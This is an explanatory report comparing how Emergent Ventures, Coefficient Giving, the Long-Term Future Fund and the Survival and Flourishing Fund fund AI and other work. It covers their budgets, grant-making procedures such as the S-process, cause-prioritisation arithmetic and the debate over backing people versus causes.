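# Emergent Ventures Compared with Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

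## The four funders and their money

Emergent Ventures, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all fund work on artificial intelligence, among other things. The economist Tyler Cowen runs Emergent Ventures, consults informal advisers about promising applications and has the final say on each grant. The other three grew out of effective altruism or are close to it, and their AI grants aim mostly to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Coefficient Giving, the largest of the four, directs a couple of hundred times as much money a year as the smallest.

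Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, using evidence and argument, and to act on them. Its adherents tend to compare problems before they compare charities, which has led them to an odd-looking mix of causes: malaria, the treatment of farm animals, pandemics and AI.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many effective altruists give it great weight because the loss would include every generation that might have followed. Funders often use the wider term "global catastrophic risk", which also covers disasters that humanity would survive. People outside the movement also worry about extinction from AI. In its call for applications for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund quotes a statement that ranks this danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers include heads of major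 AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field.

### Emergent Ventures

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University where Cowen is faculty director, launched Emergent Ventures (EV) in 2018 with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation, the charity of the technology investor Peter Thiel. Blake Masters, then the foundation's president, said the gift addressed a lack of risk-taking. He argued that academics play safe because they want their peers' esteem, and venture capitalists because they want reliable profits.

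Emergent Ventures (EV) gives most of its money to individuals in small grants. The median grant in 2019 was between $10,000 and $25,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen's Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019). One early winner received $10,000 for a machine-learning database of graffiti and told the Chronicle that access to Cowen's circle was worth more than the money. Another was a 17-year-old programmer exploring brain-computer interfaces. Applicants can be as young as 13, and the directory Granted AI also lists dedicated support for projects on India, Africa and the Caribbean, and Ukraine. Cowen told the American Economic Association that a project "can be anything" and that EV does not advertise, to avoid a flood of applications.

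Cowen announces the winners in cohorts on the blog Marginal Revolution. *Emergent Ventures winners, 29th cohort* (2023) appeared in September 2023, *Emergent Ventures winners, 46th cohort* (2025) two years later, and *Emergent Ventures winners, 59th cohort* in September 2026. The pace rose from eight or nine cohorts a year between the first two posts to thirteen in the last year. The 59th cohort has fourteen entries, including a 16-year-old on Long Island working on AI agents, a 15-year-old in Izmir combining AI with lab-grown brain tissue, an economist at the London School of Economics and a biographer in Krakow.

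EV's total spending is uncertain. In 2021 George Mason University's *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is* reported that EV had raised $60 million and funded more than 200 projects. Two years earlier Cowen had reported just over $4.25 million. The most likely reason for the increase is Fast Grants, a spin-off that Cowen set up in 2020 to get money quickly to scientists working on Covid-19. Fast Grants raised more than $50 million and made 260 awards, according to the Niskanen Center's *Tyler Cowen*. If the $60 million includes that sum, EV itself had raised at most $10 million by 2021. The project count probably excludes Fast Grants' awards, since those alone exceed 200.

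Neither Cowen nor Mercatus appears to have published a running total since. The closest thing to a count is *All 1082 grantees*, on the unofficial site Emergent Atlas. It lists members of a pair separately and includes "top-ups" (further grants to earlier winners), so it overstates the number of projects and of distinct people. It also stops at the 53rd cohort. The 40th to 53rd cohorts averaged about 15 names each, so the six that followed should add around 90. A fair guess for September 2026 is therefore 1,100 to 1,200 names. At the median grant of 2019, that many awards would have cost between $11 million and $30 million. This estimate is rough, because grants may have grown since 2019 and a median doesn't reflect the occasional large one.

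### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began as a joint project of Good Ventures and GiveWell. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist, started Good Ventures, a foundation, in 2011 with no fixed idea of what to fund. Most people told the couple to follow their passions, but the advice "didn't get us very far", Tuna recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Rather than hire staff, they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in 2007. The project took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began to operate independently in 2017, according to *Coefficient Giving* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which still has no staff.

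For most of its history, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", as its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The old name was meant to convey openness to many causes and unusual transparency. The organisation once published notes from nearly every conversation it had with experts, but stopped as it grew. The name also led some journalists to think they were meeting part of OpenAI, and some applicants to expect George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

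The only substantive change in November 2025 was that the former programme areas became funds that outside donors can join. Coefficient Giving (2025) invited enquiries from anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year. Because these donors choose a fund rather than give to the whole organisation, the split of money between causes may drift from what Coefficient itself would think best. Its staff have said they are comfortable with that. The mission did not change, and Coefficient still chooses causes by their importance, their neglect by others and the chance of progress. Most of the money also still comes from Good Ventures. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, and other donors supplied a little over $200 million of it, or about a fifth.

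Coefficient Giving's plans for AI grew very quickly in 2026. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By the spring it expected to spend around $1 billion on AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined, and said it was short of people rather than money. The head of its work on technical AI safety, security and field-building wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that by about September it was on track for more than $1 billion in that area alone, up from $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

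Its typical large grantee is an organisation with staff and a research programme. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is due to receive $68 million over three. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The grant is more than four times the total the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in its lifetime.

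### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) no longer exists. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. It pooled donations from the public and made grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and projects too new to interest a big foundation. Over nine years it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the arm of CEA that housed it. The average was about $43,000 a grant and a little under $4 million a year.

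For part of 2026, applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund knew only that it was in a "transitional period" and that money might come late. The fund eventually closed. In August its managers announced that they were stepping back, and EA Funds opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, the same day.

The outgoing lead gave several reasons for the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. In 2017 hardly anyone else made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 other funders were running high-volume programmes in the same niche. The LTFF had relied on managers who mostly did research or ran organisations, and they now thought their other work was a better use of their time. Grants to individuals, to companies or for work near political advocacy also created legal risks for CEA out of proportion to their size, and the outgoing lead had begun to choose grants with CEA's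 constraints in mind. The managers retired the name because they thought the fund's record reflected particular people's judgement, which a new team could not inherit.

The LTFF's old managers keep control of up to three-quarters of its remaining money. Most of that will go through Lightcone Commons, a new multi-donor grant round set up by Oliver Habryka, one of the managers. The rest of the LTFF's money helps start its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which opened with about $1 million. If that sum is a quarter of what remained, the LTFF had about $4 million left at the end. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It accepts applications all year.

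### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants, and a donor then decides whether to pay them. In practice the donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists him as the source of every grant, and he is the only funder of the 2026 round. The S-process is SFF's method for turning several evaluators' opinions into grant amounts. SFF would have no funds if Tallinn lost interest or lost his money.

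The Survival and Flourishing Fund's annual totals have grown, though unevenly. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds that add up to $2 million in 2019, about $19 million in 2021, a peak of $42 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024. Including the 2025 round, the total since 2019 is roughly $146 million.

SFF planned to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025 and ended up recommending $34.3 million. Nearly $10 million of that is in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. The pledges are partly meant to make grantees less dependent on a single source. SFF's published table has 88 entries, averaging about $390,000. They range from $15,950 for the Millennium Project, a futures-research group, to just over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI. Recipients are charities and some companies.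 An individual can get money only through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the grant on that person's behalf.

For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. It added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It expected to announce the main results in September and the rest by the end of November, but none appear to be public yet.

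### AI safety money in 2025 and 2026

The funders' figures measure slightly different things. Coefficient's own total of $351 million for 2025 covers technical safety, security and field-building. The 226 grants it lists publicly under its AI fund and its global catastrophic risks fund add up to about $400 million. The catastrophic risks fund also supports work that is not about AI, which may explain some of the gap.

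SFF's $34.3 million is its total for all subjects. AI received 86% of it and biosecurity 7%, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, so the AI share is closer to $30 million. The $3 million a year cited for the LTFF is an outside guess that isn't based on a recent payout report. It can't be tied firmly to either 2025 or 2026, but it fits the fund's long-run average. The staff numbers below are also outside estimates, from mid-2026.

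| Funder | AI safety money, 2025 | Grants, 2025 | Money, 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million (about $400 million on the wider count) | 226 on the wider count | On track for over $1 billion | About 70 on AI safety |
| SFF | About $30 million | 88, all subjects | $20–40 million planned, all subjects | About 8 |
| LTFF | No published total; perhaps $3 million | Not published | Closed in August; successor began with about $1 million | 1 |

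EV has no row because it has no budget for AI safety. According to the EA Forum, it set aside funding for AI in April 2022, but the money was for finding talented researchers in emerging economies.

The table shows that Coefficient shapes the field most by volume of funding. It committed about twelve times as much to AI safety in 2025 as SFF did, and the ratio will be larger for 2026 even if SFF reaches the top of its range. If the small funders matter, it is because they reach people Coefficient would not. EA Funds makes that case for its new fund, arguing that a first cheque of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens and that many institutions do not write cheques that small.

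### How close each stands to effective altruism

The LTFF was part of the effective altruism movement. Its legal home was the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and its managers had to consider the harm an unusual grant might do to the reputation of the movement as a whole. The successor fund is in the same position.

Coefficient Giving is a separate organisation that funds a broader range of work, including housing policy and economic growth. When it changed its name, some readers wondered whether it was also distancing itself from effective altruism. Its staff answered "Nope" on the movement's online forum, described effective altruists as people who share many of its goals, and promised to keep funding CEA and similar groups.

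SFF is less closely tied to effective altruism. It gave CEA $117,000 in 2025, about a third of one per cent of the round, and it does not ask its evaluators to accept the movement's ideas. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has evaluated applications for SFF three times, according to *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. After the first time, Mowshowitz wrote in *Zvi’s Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, "I do not centrally view the world in EA terms," and described deep disagreements that extended to the movement's core ideas and central organisations. SFF invited Mowshowitz back in 2024 and 2025.

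EV has no institutional link to the effective altruism movement, though the movement's main website lists *Grantee, Emergent Ventures* among the opportunities it suggests to readers.

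## How each funder decides

### Cowen's argument for a single judge

In a 2018 Marginal Revolution post, *The philosophy and practicality of Emergent Ventures*, Cowen explained why EV has one judge and no staff. He thinks the problem with large foundations is that mostly safe proposals reach the top. A proposal has to get past several people, any of whom can stop it. Each of them also has a superior to please, and recommending something risky rarely helps a career.

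Reviewing an application costs about the same whatever the size of the grant, which puts small grants at a disadvantage. A hypothetical $5,000 review would add 50% to the cost of a $10,000 grant, but only 0.5% to the cost of a $1 million grant. Foundations find small requests not worth the trouble, and many people never make them.

Cowen also thinks foundations come to serve their staff. In his view, leaders grow fond of their staff, want to keep them employed and gradually adopt their views. Keeping them employed means protecting the foundation's money and reputation, which makes everyone even more cautious.

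Cowen's remedy is "only a single layer of no", meaning that one evaluator gives the final yes or no on every proposal. The evaluator can ask referees for advice, but nobody else has a veto. There is no payroll to protect, and a tiny grant takes only the time needed to decide on it. Without staff, the evaluator also can't supervise a long list of deliverables, so Cowen expects a good one to back self-starters with their own vision over applicants with perfect paperwork. The evaluator has a reputation for finding talent at stake, and safe choices do little to build it.

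Applicants to Emergent Ventures write 1,500 words, and Cowen reads every proposal from printed piles at home, as he told the Mercatus Center in *A Behind-The-Scenes Look at Emergent Ventures so Far*. He sometimes asks follow-up questions before deciding.

Cowen says that almost all of a donor's money reaches the winners, and that another $1 million in donations means another $1 million in awards. He takes no pay and Mercatus covers the printing, so the cost of the work doesn't come out of donations. The LTFF made the same promise and raised its running costs separately, so this advantage doesn't depend on having a single evaluator.

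A funder doesn't need a single judge to make small grants. In the year to March 2023, the LTFF's team of part-time managers made 263 small grants, averaging $34,600. Cowen's point about caution is harder to dismiss, and his conclusion is modest. He thinks a single judge should decide at least 2% of philanthropy, up from roughly none in 2018. He would be right if committees miss even some good projects that a single judge would catch.

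### Coefficient's staff and the LTFF's scores

Coefficient's programme staff mostly look for projects to fund themselves, rather than waiting for applications. EA Funds describes a common form of this approach, in which a funder decides what should exist and then looks for someone to build it. This works well for ideas the funder already has, but open applications are better at finding projects the funder hasn't thought of.

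Open Philanthropy also took applications, and it published what it looked for in AI governance work. Its staff considered the applicant's theory of change (how the work is supposed to lead to a better world), track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, along with the cost-effectiveness and scale of the budget. They weighed these "holistically", without a fixed number of points for each, and then recommended the grant or turned it down.

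At the LTFF, one manager, the principal investigator, assessed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, according to its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023, when good applications were plentiful and donations scarce.

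These scores were less precise than they look, because managers were mainly estimating whether a grant would clear the bar and took little care over the exact score of one that was obviously above or below it. A manager who thought a project was a hundred times better than the marginal grant could still give it only a 5. The method remained in use after the fund ended. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale and averaging rule, with a threshold of about 2.5 to 3.

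### The S-process

SFF's recommenders do not vote. In outline, a round works like this:

1. Applicants first go to "speculation grantors", people to whom Tallinn has given a budget that they can spend immediately. In 2024 an applicant who received at least $10,000 this way was sure of a place in the main round. Recommenders could bring in others.
2. Each recommender writes a marginal value function for each applicant. This states how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. The first $100,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the next $100,000 for a nicer office.
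3. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their functions. In 2024 they had three or four meetings of three hours each.
4. Tallinn writes similar functions for the recommenders, stating how much he values putting another dollar under each one's control.
5. Software takes the recommenders in turn. Each gives the next $1,000 to whichever applicant that recommender now values most, until the budgets run out. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the final sums.

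The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed this system to favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that everyone finds acceptable. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, but they can't block it. In 2025 the recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio came to $667,000 even though at least two of them disowned it.

That year SFF divided its twelve recommenders into a main track of six and two tracks of three, one focused on freedom and one on fairness. PIBBSS, a research organisation, received a recommendation of $1,014,000, and all but $12,000 came from the freedom track. A few enthusiastic recommenders can therefore be enough to secure a large recommendation. The others may not have disliked PIBBSS, since a recommender has less reason to pay for something once a colleague has done so.

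SFF also uses an artificial recommender that averages the other recommenders' functions. In 2025, SFF allocated $3.58 million through it, about a tenth of the total, so consensus has some influence on the grants.

After the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund used the functions to calculate where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone, and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

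### One budget under three procedures

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl have $30,000 to give, and either of two projects could use all of it. Ana scores project A at 10, while Ben and Carl score it at 0. All three score project B at 5. Each score is the value of the first dollar a project receives, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $30,000.

| Procedure | Project A | Project B |
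|---|---|---|
| Ana as solo evaluator | $30,000 | $0 |
| Ben or Carl as solo evaluator | $0 | $30,000 |
| Averaged vote, one grant | $0 | $30,000 |
| Simplified S-process, equal budgets | $10,000 | $20,000 |

A averages 3.3 and B averages 5, so B wins the vote. In the S-process, each evaluator directs $10,000. Ana gives all of hers to A, because even the last dollar is worth about 6.7 to her there, while a dollar to B is never worth more than 5. Ben and Carl give theirs to B, so A gets $10,000 and B gets $20,000. If the funder trusted Ana more and let her direct $20,000, leaving Ben and Carl $5,000 each, A would get $20,000 and B $10,000.

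With a solo evaluator, the unpopular project therefore gets funded only if the evaluator happens to be someone who favors it. Three solo evaluators with $10,000 each would produce the same result as the S-process. The S-process is, in effect, several solo evaluators like Cowen who share one pool of applications, discuss them, and have a way to avoid funding the same thing twice.

The drawback is that A gets only a third of what it could use. A large organisation can probably do something with that, but at EV's scale a partial grant may be useless, for example to a teenager who needs the full price of a piece of equipment.

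### Bold bets and written criteria

Some of the other funders also defend bold bets against consensus, so the difference between them and Cowen is not simply one of method against taste. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and went on to lead Open Philanthropy, defended such bets in a 2016 essay on hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will achieve little because a few enormous successes can make up for the rest. EA Funds justifies the Transformative AI Fund on the same grounds and suggests that donors who disagree may have good reason not to give.

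Some people in this field distrust professional grantmakers as much as Cowen does. The LTFF's outgoing lead argued in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that full-time grantmakers rarely know a field deeply enough to back overlooked or low-status ideas. Oliver Habryka went further in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, saying the job is "deeply harmed by the fact that you don't get to experience things". He thinks Coefficient stayed on course only because many of its staff also did research and published their ideas, which he says they no longer do.

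The former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wants funders to decide much more methodically. The critic had spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services, where judges awarded points from a public list, such as up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing the promised number of apartments. In 2025 the critic complained that AI safety funders had nothing comparable. Open Philanthropy published its considerations without weights, and its letter rejecting the center contained no scores. The LTFF's number only summarised a manager's opinion. The critic argued that without written criteria, applicants can't plan and grantmakers drift towards what they like, which in this field means research more than advocacy.

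The critic had a stake in the matter, since the center closed for lack of money after several of these funders turned it down. The funders' replies, which come from the same account, were brief:

- One grantmaker feared that applicants would chase the targets. If meetings with Congress earned points, groups would arrange hundreds of pointless meetings.
- An LTFF manager denied that any functional fund in the world has formalised criteria, and added that the LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles.
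- Another LTFF manager had come to think that correct estimates of cost-effectiveness are very difficult, which leaves grantmakers with their best qualitative guesses.

The claim that no good fund has formal criteria is hard to defend, given the scoring guides the critic collected from other foundations. The worry about gaming is more serious. A homelessness funder can count beds and later check whether people slept in them, but nobody can count averted catastrophes, and the critic concedes that AI governance gives grantmakers almost no feedback. Written criteria would still show applicants what a funder values and make it easier to notice decisions that depart from it, though they could not show that the funder values the right things.

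### What the S-process rewards

SFF's applicants have already responded to its known preferences. After serving as a recommender in 2021, Mowshowitz published advice on how to get money from the S-process: ask for a lot, have a credible plan for spending it, tell a clear story that fits a recognised cause, know insiders and avoid anything that makes people uncomfortable.

Some of this came from the software, in which recommenders entered the value of the first dollar and the point at which more money would be useless. By default, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line between them. If an applicant could plausibly use $1 million, the 500,000th dollar counted for half as much as the first. If the applicant could use only $100,000, the value reached zero at that amount, and even that amount was hard to get.

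By the next time Mowshowitz served, applicants had apparently taken the advice. *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024) reports many requests for far more than the applicants had ever spent, presented with the kind of story the earlier post had recommended. SFF had meanwhile changed its software so that a recommender could value the first $100,000 highly and anything beyond it at nothing. Mowshowitz also tried to reward modest requests, and does not regret publishing the advice, because secrecy would have favoured insiders, who learn how the process works anyway.

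In 2024, each recommender assessed more than 100 applications and directed around $1 million. Mowshowitz read most applications once. The most reliable guide was a single hard-to-fake signal, such as a trusted person vouching for the project. Mowshowitz admits that this disadvantages outsiders, and he thinks recommenders still take too few risks.

Cowen's account of caution doesn't fit SFF well. Its recommenders don't have to get proposals past a chain of superiors, yet many of them are cautious. Lack of time may be enough to explain this, and someone who reads every application alone is also short of time.

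### Habryka's criticisms and Lightcone Commons

Habryka helped build the S-process and is proud of it, but he told Chen that the people who run SFF have become risk-averse and too opinionated about what it may fund. He said they adopted a rule that permanently bars anyone who appears to advocate violence, even through a joke told by a fictional character. He also said they stopped speculation grants to advocacy groups after about 25 organisations had been led to expect money, and he estimates that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He finds the application needlessly confusing and thinks one main round a year is too slow.

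His alternative, Lightcone Commons, opened in the summer of 2026 with a planned first round of $15 million to $25 million. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders can rank both projects and evaluators. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. Funders see where their money would go before they commit any.

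Lightcone Commons drops the special tracks, the compulsory meetings and the preference for applicants who already have a speculation grant. No funder or evaluator can block another funder's grant, though Lightcone may decline to handle the payment. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct and the platform takes another 3%, so the cost of judgement is visible, unlike at EV. The 2% fee also gives evaluators a reason to attract as much money as they can. Lightcone's staff rate each application before the evaluators read it, which could give the staff more influence than the promise of neutrality suggests.

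Habryka is describing a rival in SFF, and he changed some of his text after commenters on the launch post corrected it. They said that SFF recommenders can consider applicants who have no speculation grant and need only skim most applications. Lightcone Commons expected to announce its first grants around 23 October, but no results appear to be public yet.

### Objections to Emergent Ventures

EV risks inheriting Cowen's blind spots. He answers that foundations make mistakes too, and that his should be weighed against the good bets a committee would have refused. A solo evaluator might also favour projects that flatter the evaluator. The advice on Marginal Revolution for avoiding this is to give to someone "who you are happy to see rise in status". That is reasonable advice for donors, but it is less helpful to an applicant whose work Cowen doesn't appreciate, unless the applicant can turn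 to another evaluator.

Cowen told the Mercatus Center that he did not expect EV to grow tenfold, because it depends on his own time and attention. He would rather see many other people open temporary funds that close once they have spent their money, though EV itself is still running after eight years. He imagines donors choosing between a Steven Pinker fund one year and an Ezra Klein fund a few years later.

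SFF has done something close to what Cowen plans. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson received $200,000 of Tallinn's money as a speculation grantor, to give to charitable organisations as he saw fit. SFF later tops up a grantor's budget according to what the main recommenders think of the grants, whereas nobody reviews Cowen's grants in this way.

Cowen's short descriptions of EV's winners do not explain why he chose them over other applicants. He has given only general grounds for rejection: too little detail to show that a plan is feasible, a field that already has plenty of money, or a failure to follow the instructions. He has encouraged some unsuccessful applicants to try again, which is the closest EV comes to an appeals process. The Transformative AI Fund, by contrast, promises quarterly reports with sample explanations of its choices.

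Cowen saves time by not explaining his decisions, and Mowshowitz's experience suggests that applicants would soon learn to imitate whatever EV praised. But a donor who wants to know whether Cowen is a good judge can see only the people he chose, not whether he turned down many talented applicants.

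## Backing people or backing causes

Coefficient Giving, the LTFF and SFF mostly start from a problem and look for people to work on it, while Cowen starts from a person and lets that person choose the problem. The difference matters most in AI, because a talented person can make the technology safer or simply more powerful.

### The arithmetic of causes

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* argues that the choice of cause is the most important decision a philanthropist makes. The organization's staff have investigated hundreds of causes since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. Funding often isn't proportional to need. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about a hundred times as much research funding.

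Karnofsky devised Coefficient's three criteria, importance, neglectedness and tractability, around 2013. In late 2014 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defined the three factors so that they multiply to the good done by an extra dollar, as the EA Forum's *ITN framework* explains:

- Importance, or scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability, or solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
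- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Lead poisoning makes a good example. It kills more than 1.5 million people a year, and until 2024 philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on it. Several diseases with a similar health burden attracted a hundred times more. Suppose that one of them also kills 1.5 million people a year, and that doubling the money spent on either problem would prevent 1% of the deaths. (The 1% is invented.)

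| | Lead poisoning | Better-funded disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted by solving 1% of the problem | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Share solved by doubling the money | 1% | 1% |
| Cost of doubling the money | $15 million | $1.5 billion |
| Cost per death averted | $1,000 | $100,000 |

Lead is a hundred times more cost-effective, purely because it started with less money. The advantage shrinks as more funders arrive. If spending on lead rose to $60 million a year and each doubling still prevented 1% of the original deaths, the next doubling would cost $4,000 per death averted.

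The formula is true by definition, since the units cancel. The estimates that go into it are where a funder can go wrong. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a careers-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, is frank about several weak points:

- Returns have to diminish as a problem attracts more money. 80,000 Hours thinks they usually do.
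- Other funders must be neglecting the problem for bad reasons. They may be staying away because nothing works.
- The funder needs a common measure for very different benefits. 80,000 Hours treats cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01% as equal to saving 10 million years of healthy life every year. It admits that it doesn't fully explain such trade-offs and that people with other values would make different ones.
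- The result depends on where one draws the boundaries. Malaria looks more pressing than "global health", although it is part of global health.

Cause prioritisation would be hard to defend if the rankings kept reversing, or if the best projects in low-ranked causes regularly beat good projects in high-ranked ones. Coefficient has already changed its weights, giving more to the size of a problem and somewhat less to tractability, which it has found hard to judge in advance. It cites the campaign to allow more housing, which it backed early and which has since won major reforms in New York and California.

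For AI risk, importance and tractability are both largely guesses, and neglectedness is changing fast. If Coefficient were the only funder, the roughly sixfold growth of its AI safety spending since 2024 would cut the value of an extra dollar to about a sixth of what it was. The danger or the supply of good projects would have to have grown as much to offset that. That may have happened, but the case for AI safety as a cause now depends much less on neglect than it did when the LTFF started.

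### EV's theory of talent

EV's theory is that giving able people money, recognition and contacts early makes them more ambitious, and that this is worth doing whatever they go on to work on. Cowen thinks institutions invest too little in developing talent. In the Mercatus Center's *New Emergent Ventures Vertical Supports Talent Identification Projects*, he argues that economic and social barriers stop many talented people from reaching their potential, and that early support can lower those barriers. The announcement also opened another programme for people who find and train young scientists, with an application meant to take less than half an hour.

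Winners get more than money. *Emergent Ventures AI* (technicalities, 2022), a forum post, lists cash, an annual conference, mentorship and "most of a shiny hero licence", which is slang for permission to attempt something great. When Cowen gives a teenager a grant, the teenager and their parents learn that a serious person thinks the plan is worth trying.

EV's approach of backing people works only if Cowen can recognise unusual ability from a short application. The grant also has to change what the winner does, since the most driven applicants might have succeeded anyway. And ambitious people have to do much more good than harm on average, because EV doesn't try to steer them.

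The first two assumptions could in principle be tested by tracking the winners, the applicants Cowen almost funded and those he rejected at once. If the winners and the near misses did equally well, EV would be finding talent without adding much to it. If the winners did no better than the applicants he rejected at once, EV wouldn't even be finding talent. The third assumption is harder to test and matters most for AI.

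Effective altruists agree with Cowen that individuals differ enormously. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. But a funder can choose a cause first and still look for exceptional people within it. Open Philanthropy did so in April 2022, when it recommended about $1.84 million over five years for eleven doctoral students in machine learning, or roughly $167,000 each. It chose them for their academic ability and their interest in making AI's long-term effects central to their research. Coefficient will even stay out of a promising cause if it can't find the right person to lead the work.

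The funders differ mainly on whether it matters which field a talented person ends up in. In its December 2021 grant report, the Long-Term Future Fund worried that some of the researchers a programme brought into AI safety from other disciplines might not stay. It funded the programme anyway, partly to learn how many would. Cowen, by contrast, could count a grant as a success even if the winner left AI for archaeology, as long as they did brilliant work there.

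### The Howard Hughes study

The best evidence for funding people over projects comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity, supports investigators for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, has shorter review cycles, expects specified results and is less forgiving when a scientist applies for renewal.

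HHMI selects scientists who are already exceptional, so a simple comparison with other scientists would overstate the benefit of its funding. To reduce this bias, the economists compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier careers most resembled those of the HHMI group, and measured how each group's output changed over time.

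By their preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than any the scientist had published before the appointment. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that the investigators took bigger risks, as Cowen would hope.

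The study has limits even within biology. HHMI's selectors may have noticed promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. HHMI's grants are also large, so some of the effect may come from more money rather than more freedom.

HHMI's investigators were in a very different position from a 16-year-old with $15,000. They already ran laboratories, and selectors could read years of their published work. Their support lasted for years, while a typical EV grant is small and may never be repeated. The study shows what freedom does for people who have already proved themselves, so it doesn't directly test EV's main claim, which is about people without a track record.

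AI safety adds a different problem. Azoulay and his co-authors could measure success by citations, and a failed biology project usually does little harm beyond wasting time and money. A brilliant paper that makes AI systems more capable would count as a success by that measure, but many of SFF's recommenders might consider it harmful. Their result is still a good argument for giving proven safety researchers long, flexible grants, which Coefficient could do without giving up its choice of cause.

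### The 2022 tranche for AI talent

A special gift from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, supported EV's April 2022 tranche for AI talent in emerging economies, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI for Emergent Ventures* (2022). The announcement cites credential requirements, slow reviews and ageism as barriers that keep AI talent from seeking support, and does not mention safety.

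Schmidt Futures took account of the dangers in a separate programme. *Eric Schmidt’s new AI2050 Fund* describes that programme's commitment of $125 million over five years to researchers working on problems that society must solve to benefit from AI. EV's tranche did not require recipients to work on those problems.

Neither the size of the gift nor a list of recipients appears to be public. One possible recipient is VMind, an AI project whose two founders were based in Bogotá and Cambridge, Massachusetts. It appears in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, 22nd cohort* (2022), published six months after the tranche opened. But that post has a separate heading for Ukraine and none for AI, so Schmidt's money may not have funded VMind.

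At least one reader of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about extinction from AI, was hostile to the tranche. A well-known member had posted the announcement there three weeks after publishing a story in which AI kills everyone. The reader asked why anyone who believed such a thing would advertise grants for AI research. More talented people in the field could speed up progress towards the systems that many of the forum's members feared.

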